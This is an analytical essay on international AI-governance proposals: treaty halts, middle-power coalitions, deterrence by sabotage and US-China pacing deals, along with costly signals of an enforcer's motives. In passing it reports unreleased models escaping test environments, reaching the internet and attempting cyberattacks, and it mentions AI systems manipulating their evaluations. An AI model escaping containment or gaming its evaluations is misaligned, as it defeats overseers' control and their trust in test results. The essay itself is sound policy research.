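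Changes within a single case are more informative because fewer things vary. CoCom's purpose stayed much the same between 1950 and 1954, but allied support for broad controls rose with the Korean War and fell after it. This suggests partners respond to how much they fear the target, whatever the leading country's reasons.

The nuclear negotiations of 1946 and 1968 involved the same technology and the same main rivals, and both times the negotiators spoke of a danger to all mankind. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and asked the Soviet Union to stop before it had caught up. By 1968 both had large arsenals, and most of the new duties fell on other countries. Zaidi and Dafoe think that nuclear and conventional parity in 1946 might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The change in the superpowers' relative position seems to explain the different outcomes better than any change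 in what they feared, though Stalin's death and two decades of crises also separate the two dates.

Parity may help an AI agreement less than a nuclear one. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Two equal powers that both held the dominance belief might therefore still find it hard to stop.

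## Which motive do proposed AI agreements rely on, and who would join?

Recent proposals for limiting AI try to avoid that difficulty in different ways. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) depends on the United States and China fearing uncontrolled AI more than they fear each other. Conjecture and ControlAI, whose staff wrote the taxonomy of three doctrines, want middle powers (sizeable countries other than those two) to begin without them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to deter each other with threats, whether or not they sign an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that Washington press China into a deal that slows AI development in both countries.

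| Proposal | Belief it depends on | Who has to stop or slow down | What holdouts face | Who might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Catastrophe belief in Washington and Beijing | Every member, including the superpowers | Loss of chips, then sanctions, then force | Both superpowers, on their present views |
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Either belief, among middle powers | Members first, then everyone | Trade limits that grow into full isolation | The superpowers and states that depend on them |
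| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Dominance belief in each great power | Any state close to superintelligence | Sabotage | No state has to agree |
| Goldstein and Salib | Fear of AI in Washington, fear of second place in Beijing | The United States and China | Economic pressure on China | American hawks, and China if the terms favour the leader |

### A halt led by the two superpowers

Governments that signed *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be endorsing a catastrophe belief, because in the preamble the parties declare themselves alarmed by the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone. But Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so some states might support it without worrying about losing control of AI.

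The United States and China would have to be sincerely committed to an agreement, because they would give up the most. The United States would surrender its lead, and both would have to enforce the agreement on everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let others continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

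Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, including holdouts who say they are building something harmless. This makes the rule easier to apply, since nobody has to prove intent. But a government that sees AI as an ordinary technology would be treated as a threat to humanity for training a large model.

Outsiders would get rewards for joining and face penalties for staying out. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses and giving poorer members technical help. The United States and China would pay the regular budget, which would partly solve the free-riding problem. Outsiders would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would stop importing AI services from them so that companies in those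 countries couldn't profit by skipping safety rules. If a state still moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate to cyber operations, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware.

MIRI expects the coalition's advantage to grow as an outsider's chips wear out and become obsolete, but this would happen only if research stopped too. Suppose an outsider lost a fifth of its chip capacity each year, while better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third. The outsider could then do 2.4 times as much each year as the year before (0.8 × 3). Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict both training and research on making it more efficient, which would give members one more thing to police and prospective members another reason to refuse.

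MIRI acknowledges that small countries have little intelligence capacity of their own and may hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is large relative to their economies. They may also object to how the superpowers would govern the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, wherever it took place. Sixteen H100 chips can do 10²² operations in about a week, so a Brazilian university with a modest cluster might need permission from Washington and Beijing. Other states could recommend amendments, but the governing council would be free to ignore them.

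*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that rules are legitimate only with the participation of those who have to obey them. It criticises Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate AI regulation and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. The MIRI draft does better than that plan because it includes the main rival. But it does little for the developing countries that Ryan considers among the most exposed to AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks and wants at the centre of standard-setting.

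The two superpowers would also escape some of the controls they imposed on others. The council would have to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own sites. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese project, it would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence. It could then act without the council's permission, because the draft allows any member with credible evidence to take "protective actions" against another. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States could presumably block a finding against itself. The treaty would therefore rely largely on mutual threats between the superpowers, as does the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

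Those threats work only if there is time to carry them out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers and finds that it lasts only while each can still respond in time to a secret advance by the other. Suppose a country that cheated would need a 12-month head start to gain a decisive advantage, and the other country would need four months to notice and five to respond. The pause could hold, because the victim would have responded within nine months. If AI became good enough at research that a six-month head start was decisive, the pause would fail, even if both governments feared a catastrophe as much as before. The catastrophe belief might persuade the two powers to sign, but how long they complied would also depend on what each thought the other could gain by cheating.

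Leaving would also be hard. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack it if it later moved towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the NPT. If the United States or China signed, it would be accepting in advance that changing its mind could justify an attack.

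Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither superpower was worried enough to agree to a halt. Little had changed by the Washington summit in September 2026, when Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route that starts with declarations and secure communication between officials. The incident channel agreed at the summit resembles one of these early steps.

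American hawks have another objection, which fear of catastrophe would not remove. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that international AI rules, particularly those China proposes, would hurt the United States disproportionately. It says China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block enforcement against itself, whereas it says other countries enforce treaties as law. Someone who believed this could be terrified of superintelligence and still reject a treaty because they expected only one side to obey it. Better inspections would help, but a Chinese veto over them would confirm the suspicion.

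If the superpowers did sign, Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) warns that this assumes each superpower can get its allies to join, which will be harder if more states build advanced AI or distance themselves from both superpowers. Responses to the American chip controls suggest that allies and partners comply partly and bargain over the rest, and the MIRI draft would require much more than those controls did.

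### Starting without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI's proposal appeals to middle powers that can't win the AI race and have little influence over how others run it, and it doesn't assume that either superpower is willing to join. Members would accept limits and inspections like those in the MIRI draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member crossed agreed red lines, all members would move together to stricter controls, sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

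The proposal gives governments three risks to avoid by joining, which are extinction, permanent domination by one actor, and a devastating war between major powers. Concern about any one of them would be enough for a government to join. India might worry mostly about Chinese or American dominance and Germany about loss of control, yet both could sign the same text.

The penalties would begin only once members had at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, a government could sign without losing trade or provoking Washington alone. The European Union, Britain and Canada together produce about 23% of world output at market exchange rates, but have about 7% of the world's people. With India, which has nearly 18%, they would pass both thresholds. Without India, they would need several large developing countries, for example Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil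 and Bangladesh. Rich countries could not start the agreement alone, which should help its legitimacy.

The coalition's leverage also depends on its control over chips. The Netherlands would bring ASML's lithography machines. Taiwan and South Korea would add far more leverage than their shares of GDP or population suggest, but both depend on the United States for their defence. The superpowers could build their own supply chains within several years, so the coalition would have to use its leverage early. Conjecture and ControlAI concede that a superpower might accept even complete isolation for a chance of total victory if it thought superintelligence was within reach.

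In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks the plan is unworkable. He sees no way that the American government would let another country dictate what it does on AI, and he doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome foreign regulation. He praises the proposal's honesty about what it would take, which he takes to include threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. But he calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and says any member that defects would gain a lot. Governments short of money and struggling to keep their standing would be asked to use their leverage for a global mission, and Leicht expects them to distrust anyone who suggests it.

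The design already partly addresses defection. If all members escalate together, Washington can't single out the first one for retaliation, and if penalties start only once the threshold is reached, no member suffers losses for a coalition that never forms. Drezner similarly found that broad sanctions coalitions did well only with an organisation behind them. But the organisations in his sample mostly helped their members against much weaker targets. Washington could offer a single member chips, defence guarantees or lower tariffs worth more than anything the coalition could offer, and each defection would make the next one more attractive.

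Another reply to Leicht's argument about national interest is that avoiding extinction is in every country's interest. Leicht acknowledges this view but says that, even if it is true, nobody has got far in persuading others of it. That objection is about politics today and could soon be out of date. Leicht also thinks that middle powers might try to halt AI development if advanced AI threatened them badly enough. He says that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, although using it would be economically suicidal. He wants to keep them from becoming that desperate by helping them with AI strategy, defences against misuse and economic resilience. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether middle powers should prepare a coalition before they are desperate, when doing so would be politically harder but more likely to work.

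### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal requires the least of the states involved. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates its premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Fear of losing control could also motivate the threat of sabotage, but the dominance belief is enough on its own. A Chinese government that was certain American engineers could control a superintelligence would have an especially strong reason to stop them from finishing it.

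*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation (stopping the uncontrolled spread of capabilities such as advanced chips) and competitiveness, and calls deterrence the linchpin. Of these, most third states would notice nonproliferation. Great powers would withhold chips from them while continuing to compete with each other, so these states would face restrictions without an equal limit on the great powers or a vote on the rules. They might tolerate this, but they would have little reason to call it legitimate.

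*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), compares the proposal to mutual assured destruction but calls the sabotage preventive, which is an important difference from the nuclear case. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project has to act before the danger is visible, based on a judgement about what the project would eventually have produced. The line it is trying to stop rivals from crossing is also vague, since superintelligence would come at the end of a long series of improvements, each of which might look like ordinary commercial progress.

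AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal acknowledges. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and its opponent's intelligence service would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it weren't. An alarm would then be correct only about 30% of the time, so most sabotage would hit a project that posed no immediate danger. The victim would know this and conclude that its opponent simply wanted to hold it back.

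Hendrycks and Khoja put their hopes in stabilising measures. An obvious one would be to let each side inspect the other's largest data centres, which would reduce false alarms. But two powers that had agreed on inspections, and on what inspectors should look for, would already have negotiated much of a treaty.

Threats could also lead to an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war to stop the Americans from going on to build superintelligence. To avoid war, the two governments agree on mostly one-sided monitoring, in which China checks that American development is moving slowly. China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

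The enforcer in this scenario, China, is behind and acts out of fear of domination. Other states can still easily understand its demand, because China is asking the United States to slow down without claiming the lead for itself. Many third states would presumably prefer an American slowdown to an American victory. But they would object to China's threat of nuclear war, which endangers them too, and they might worry about China's position once the Americans had slowed down.

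### Pressure for a mutual slowdown

Goldstein and Salib wrote in October 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development. They connect those calls to incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The case for slowing down comes from a fear of losing control, but Goldstein and Salib analyse China's likely response in terms of relative position. They argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

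Throttling here appears to mean using American economic leverage to hold back Chinese AI. The subtitle of their article, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, reads as an offer by Washington to give up that pressure if China slowed down as well. That would differ from Amodei's plan, which keeps the chip controls while asking for Chinese cooperation. Exchanging the controls for a verified slowdown would also be easier to reconcile with a catastrophe belief, because the United States would be giving up leverage for safety on terms China could meet.

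Treating both countries equally does not by itself solve the follower's problem of being in second place. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and both countries halve their speed. China would then take 16 months to reach the point the Americans have reached today. If both stopped completely, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* also assumes that mutual restraint lowers the danger and the costs for both sides while preserving their shares of strategic control. The follower objects to preserving those shares, even though the leader benefits.

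A deal could slow both countries while letting China gradually catch up. If American developers worked at half their present speed and Chinese developers at three-quarters of theirs, an eight-month gap would close in 32 months, and neither country would be locked into second place. But the US government would have to fear uncontrolled AI enough to give up its lead voluntarily, and someone who shares Amodei's view of Chinese developers would see a closing gap as a danger in itself.

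After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1, Goldstein and Salib called international collaboration the rational American response in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). The next month, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they urged both governments to back a single laboratory that would be the best in the world. If it worked, neither country would come second. But each government would have to trust that the other was not secretly running a better laboratory, and a joint laboratory that lost control of its system would harm everyone just as much as a national one would.

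The threat of throttling has its own problems. On Drezner's evidence, a rival will concede less than a friend would under the same pressure, and China has already reduced its dependence on American chips. China would also have to believe both that Washington would tighten the restrictions if China refused and that it would relax them if China agreed, and these beliefs are in tension. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. A government that took this intermediate approach might trade away restrictions too readily for Beijing to fear tighter ones, yet keep enough of them that Beijing would doubt any promise of relief.

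The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, is more hopeful about pacing and says it requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. It adds that important groups may not join the discussion until Washington or Beijing treats pacing as a priority, or at least a possibility. On this view, a clear signal from one government might help before anyone makes a threat.

If the two governments cannot reach an agreement, they could still make their own systems safer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that each develop AI and reduce its risks for its own national security, whatever the other does. They would still discuss safety practices, partly to prevent accidents that could spread across borders. This plan needs no enforcement or shared belief, but it covers only the precautions that each country would take alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard that greatly fears defeat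 often chooses to race even when the leader has paused.

### Can fear of a single winner unite everyone else?

The designs show that the two beliefs do not correspond neatly to narrow and broad coalitions. Nearly every government is certain to lose a race to superintelligence. If it thinks the winner could dominate everyone else, it has good reason to stop any country from winning, and it shares that reason with about 190 others. Scholars of international relations call joining forces against the strongest power *balancing*. The alternative is *bandwagoning*, or siding with the power expected to win.

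A coalition based on balancing would have a clear advantage over one based on catastrophe, because governments find it easy to believe that a powerful foreign state might dominate them. It has happened to many of them, and they don't have to accept contested technical arguments about whether engineers can control a superintelligence. That could be enough to bring in states that, according to Leicht, remain unpersuaded about extinction.

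But such states agree only on what they want to avoid. Some would support a universal halt. Others would be satisfied if China caught up with the United States, since two equal superpowers might restrain each other. Others would want access to the technology for themselves, and Li Qiang's warning about an "exclusive game" was well designed to appeal to them. Someone who fears a catastrophe would see no improvement in either Chinese parity or wider access, because both leave more countries building the dangerous systems. Fear of dominance may therefore produce a broad coalition against the leader that breaks up when its members have to choose a rule.

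The other difficulty is bandwagoning, which *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". According to the paper, the wager can succeed only if a weaker state's patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids an extremely destructive war between major powers. Even then, the weaker state would have no recourse against anything the patron chose to do.

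Siding with a superpower can look much better than that. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to negotiate a close alignment with the United States, which gave it a place in the American data-centre industry and access to advanced models. Chatham House calls it a valued partner rather than a vassal. Alignment appeals especially to states with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties to a superpower. These include some of the countries a coalition would need most, such as those in the chip supply chain.

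A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two beliefs affect a middle power's choice between joining the coalition and staying loyal to its patron. Suppose the middle power values a world without superintelligence at 1, and disaster or a rival's victory at 0. It thinks its patron has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first. If the patron does so, keeps control and avoids a ruinous war, a loyal ally gets either 0.5 or 0.8, depending on how well the patron treats it, while a state that had joined a failed coalition gets 0.3. Joining raises the coalition's chance of success by 10 percentage points. The table gives the chance of success that the coalition must already have for joining to be worthwhile.

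| Chance that the patron keeps control and avoids ruinous war | Ally gets 0.5 | Ally gets 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 70% |
| 50% | Joins whatever the chance | 49% |

Distrust of the patron (the left-hand column) and fear of a disaster (the lower row) both make the coalition more attractive to a state. The patron can do more about distrust. It can try to win an ally's trust by promising chips, money and a say in decisions, and it can make that offer to one important state at a time. Fear of a disaster is harder to reduce, because the promised benefits are worthless if the patron loses control. The patron would have to show that its systems were safe. In this example, an offer also has less effect on a state that fears a disaster, which still joins at 49%, while a confident one requires 70%.

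The coalition can make offers and threats too. If members' trade restrictions left a state outside a successful coalition with 0.9 instead of 1, the 70% in the table would fall to about 52%. Both treaty proposals include import bans for this purpose. The bans will do little until states think the coalition has a reasonable chance of succeeding, and the first governments to join have to act on hope or conviction.

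A patron's promises are weak because the ally has to rely on them when the patron no longer needs it. Forethought, a research organisation, therefore advises middle powers to keep whatever leverage they can, by building factories, robots and semiconductors that powerful AI would still need, and by maintaining nuclear forces where they have them. It also mentions putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, so that the United States could not safely break its word. Finally, it proposes that middle powers try to ensure that a superintelligence would refuse to crush them. These are ways to bargain with the likely winner without wholly trusting it. A government that managed this would have less reason to join a coalition against the winner, although the winner could still lose control of its AI.

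Most current plans for cooperation among middle powers aim for less than a halt or a grand bargain. The Chatham House paper argues for national strategies to develop and use AI on a country's own terms. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups of countries that combine complementary strengths, since full independence in AI is out of reach. Such groups might later become the core of a balancing coalition, because their members would be used to working together. They might equally give each member more to offer a superpower in a deal.

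Fear of dominance can therefore draw many states into an agreement, but it is less effective at keeping them there. The leading power can use inducements to win over the states it most needs, and the rest may discover that they wanted different things. States that fear catastrophe would be harder to win over, but far fewer governments seem to fear it strongly. A coalition that drew on both fears, as Conjecture and ControlAI propose, would probably start larger than one that relied on fear of catastrophe alone. Its members would have to agree early that the limit applies to them too, before those that fear only foreign dominance start their own programmes.

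### Would leaders who restrained themselves also enforce?

Enforcement has to be believable as well as popular. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to use force against an AI project, which would weaken deterrence. But he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the limit on others.

A government that stops developing superintelligence because it thinks the technology would kill everyone gains almost nothing if another country continues, so it has a good reason to join an agreement.

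However, forcing a rival to halt an AI project can be riskier than halting one's own. Suppose a leading state thinks that a rival's project has a 5% chance of causing extinction. It might well halt an equally dangerous project at home, giving up profits and some military power. But halting the rival's project by force might carry a 20% chance of nuclear war. If the state considers nuclear war a third as bad as extinction, the attack would do as much expected harm as a 6.7% chance of extinction, so the state would hold back. If the rival had no nuclear weapons and the chance of a wider war were 1%, the state would attack.

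So Barnett's claim is most plausible for export controls, sanctions and action against weaker states, and least plausible for action against the great powers, whose projects matter most. An enforcer that acted on these calculations would be harsher with small countries than with nuclear-armed ones, much as American policy on proliferation was gentler with countries the United States needed. Small countries would probably see this as evidence that the enforcer wanted to dominate, even if its only motive was fear of catastrophe.

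Self-restraint also doesn't prove that a country is worried, since one with a comfortable lead may lose little by pausing. Other countries might halt because voters are angry about lost jobs, or because joining gives them access to computing clusters. These countries might not support a costly embargo later, and even a frightened government may leave enforcement to others.

Leaders would also have to decide on a penalty early. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a handful, and that no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Enforcement therefore has to come before a dangerous system exists. At that stage, the enforcer could show other states a data centre and an estimate of what it might produce. Those states would have to decide whether the enforcer was acting out of fear of the system or of the country building it.

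## How can an enforcer show which fear moves it?

Suppose the leading AI power asks Malaysia to help cut off chips to a state that has broken an agreed limit, and says the offender's project endangers everyone. A power that only wanted to stay ahead would say the same, because other governments will sacrifice more to prevent a disaster than to protect someone else's lead. So Malaysia would learn little about the power's motive from what it says.

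Even a sincere government could reach the same policy from either belief. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of a report from the American think tank Institute for Progress, advises extending the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks". Someone who wanted the lead for its own sake would give the same advice.

In political science, *reassurance* is a state's attempt to convince another that their goals are compatible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is harder than convincing an opponent that you are ready to fight. One reason is that observers often can't tell which issue motivated an act. When Washington restricts chips, its concern may be uncontrolled AI, Taiwan or its own companies' sales. A state with hostile aims has reason to name whichever issue its audience minds least, which could well be safety.

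### Which acts would separate the two motives?

Third states would learn more from a *costly signal*, an act that shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would have to give up too much to do it. At least five acts might qualify.

A leader could try to show its motive by accepting the same limits and inspections as everyone else. How much this would show depends on what "the same" means. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power for training and the follower has 20. A freeze at present levels would keep the leader five times ahead, so a leader seeking dominance could easily accept it. A common cap of 100 would require no cuts from the leader at first but would let the follower catch up. A common cap of 20 would force the leader to switch off 80 units at once, which a leader seeking dominance would strongly oppose.

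Giving up part of the lead is a more direct signal, because the leader surrenders what a dominance-seeker wants. Amodei's plan preserves the American lead, so it can't send this signal, however sincere he is. Anthropic has decided to give up some privacy by admitting outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This could help show that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but Beijing would learn almost nothing from it about whether Washington wants to stay ahead.

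The leader could also let others judge violations. A dominance-seeker wants to punish its rival for getting close, whether or not the rival has broken a rule, so it has reason to keep that decision for itself. As with Security Council approval, outsiders are most reassured by the verdict of judges who don't usually side with the leader. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige developers to slow or pause particular work. Her examples include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations. The country with the most advanced AI would probably reach such thresholds first, so accepting them would mean agreeing to slow or pause work before its rival had to.

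Punishing an ally for the same offence also gives some evidence of an enforcer's motive. A leader that fears one particular rival has little reason to cut off a friend, but one that wants to be the sole winner does, just as the superpowers had reasons to keep nuclear weapons from their own allies. If Washington cut off a British laboratory, it would show that the limit was not simply aimed at China, but not that the United States had no wish to dominate.

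Finally, the leader could lift its measures once the target complied. A dominance-seeker would rather keep them, since they still slow the rival down. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that coercion needs both a believable threat and a believable promise of restraint if the target complies. Iraq's leaders, for example, stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors in the 1990s after they came to think that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions.

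This last signal comes too late, because the target has to comply before it finds out whether the sender will keep its word. A sender could partly solve this by making the relief automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. An AI agreement could reverse this default, so that chip restrictions lapsed after a year unless inspectors reported that the violation was continuing.

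### Five ways to make a promise believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. If it can't, a frightened adversary might attack before the American systems are ready. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of cost and one way to remove the option of making such a threat.

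| Method | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Researchers' time spent on making AI systems obey that vow |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding for the same research year after year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Chips held abroad, which the host may seize if the promise is broken |
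| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option itself | AI systems that cannot or will not help with an attack |

In their model, a sunk cost cannot show that a leader is restrained. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one (the numbers are invented). The restrained leader will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive leader will accept up to 60, because it avoids the war and then gets to dominate. The aggressive leader will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

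Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of domination, which is 50 in this example. Both kinds of leader then make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it even though it still doesn't know which kind it is facing.

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking such a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. They suggest giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force, which would make a broken promise more visible. But the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled first strike might not meet that part of the definition, because it might last only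 hours and involve no soldiers.

Reducible costs don't rely on voters. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely because the chips would stay useful, whereas a cash deposit would stop restraining the United States once it got the money back. Patell and Guest acknowledge that an aggressive United States might retake the chips by force. It would then have to strike its adversary and the host at once, which is harder than striking the adversary alone.

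A foreclosure guarantee would be the most reassuring but is the furthest from being possible. Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse a category of request. Even if they could, adversaries would have to check that the known systems lacked the dangerous capabilities or would refuse to use them, and that no secret systems existed. The guarantee would have to cover every later system that the current ones helped to build, and perhaps ordinary science too, because a harmless-looking research system could contribute to a new weapon. A system whose principles nobody could alter would be dangerous if its makers had chosen the wrong ones, so someone with a catastrophe belief would have good reason to oppose that kind of reassurance.

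### When power and intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that affect most of these methods. The first is that a state's promise has to hold in a future where that state may be far stronger and richer. A deposit worth $500 billion sounds enormous now, but the state might hardly miss it if AI had multiplied its economy. Other countries might also have lost the means to punish the state for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest that the state could deposit things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

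Yoder makes a similar point about rising powers. A weak state may cooperate because others would punish it if it didn't, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will act once they can no longer do so. A Chinese government that respected every limit while it was behind, for example, might behave differently after overtaking the United States.

The second difficulty is that intentions can change. A sincere government may lose an election, or its leaders may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds off from war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it expects from war divided by the harm it expects from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as harmful to the rival as war, it will tolerate a 10% chance. With a 4% chance each year, the cumulative chance would exceed that level in the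 third year. Beijing and other governments have already seen such a change, when the United States joined the 2015 agreement with Iran under one president and left it three years later under another.

Reassurance does not have to be complete, though. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would misuse one. A modest signal could be enough to keep a rival with these doubts from attacking. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

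### How is the motive behind a sanction different?

Patell and Guest ask what a leader would do with its power after winning. A state asked to join an embargo wants to know why the leader is punishing someone now. The leader's motive for imposing sanctions may not predict how it would later use its power. A government might impose sanctions only because it feared a catastrophe, end up with the only superintelligence, and then use it to subdue its rivals. Another might impose sanctions to protect its lead but have no wish to threaten any country's survival. The target of a sanction needs reassurance about both questions, because it has to comply now and live with the leader afterwards.

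Both of the difficulties they describe also apply here. A leader may promise to lift a chip embargo and then become too powerful for anyone to hold it to the promise, or a new administration may keep the embargo for commercial reasons. Their distinction between revealing a motive and making it matter less applies as well. If chip restrictions really did lapse automatically, the target could comply without first deciding what the sender wanted.

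Patell and Guest's pessimism about sunk costs doesn't fully apply to disputes over sanctions. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Patell and Guest's aggressive leader will always accept larger sunk costs than the restrained leader because it gains more from being believed. In a dispute over sanctions, a leader that fears catastrophe may instead be the one willing to give up more for other states' help, because it may need the embargo to succeed more than a leader that merely wants to win.

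*Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of Kydd's model, strongly supports the model's predictions about the direction in which signals affect behaviour. But in a laboratory the experimenter sets the players' payoffs, whereas outsiders have to guess how much a government values winning.

### How much would a signal have to cost?

An example with invented numbers shows when a signal works. Suppose third states joining an embargo would raise the leader's chance of eventually winning the AI race by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5. A dominance-seeking leader values winning at 100 and ignores the risk of catastrophe, so the embargo is worth 20 to it. A catastrophe-fearing leader values winning as much but also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, so the embargo is worth 70 to it (20 + 50).

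Third states could then agree to join only if the leader first paid 30, for example into a fund for countries that lose chip sales. The dominance-seeking leader would refuse and the catastrophe-fearing one would accept, as they would for any payment between 20 and 70. The table shows what happens when the prize for winning is larger.

| Value of winning | Most a dominance-seeking leader would pay | Most a catastrophe-fearing leader would pay |
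|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 70 |
| 250 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 250 |

If winning is worth 250, giving up 30 proves nothing, because both leaders would do it. The sacrifice now has to be above 50, or above 200 if winning is worth 1,000. Third states don't know how much the leader values winning, so to be safe they should assume the largest plausible value. A government that talks about AI as the key to permanent supremacy therefore has to give up more to prove that it has any other motive.

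A leader that pays enough shows third states that it fears a catastrophe, but it may still want to win as much as the other leader does. A leader that cared only about catastrophe would pay no more than 50, and once the prize reached 250, no payment could distinguish it from a dominance-seeker.

Giving up some of its lead shows a leader's motive better than paying money does, because the more the leader values winning, the more it sacrifices. Suppose the embargo raises the leader's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but the leader has to accept terms that lower it by slightly more. A leader that seeks dominance now loses by accepting, whether it values winning at 100 or 1,000, but one that fears catastrophe still gains almost 50 from the lower risk of disaster.

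That assumes the leader thinks its rival would be equally careful. If it thinks the rival is 25 percentage points more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, moving 20 points of the chance of winning to the rival adds 5 points to the risk of catastrophe (0.2 × 25). This cancels the embargo's whole safety benefit, so the catastrophe-fearing leader will refuse as well. Yoder describes this as a common barrier to reassurance: the most prominent signals harm even honest states. An American government's refusal to give up its lead is therefore only weak evidence that it wants to dominate, because it may think, as Amodei does, that Chinese developers would take greater risks.

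### Why might a target reject a sincere signal?

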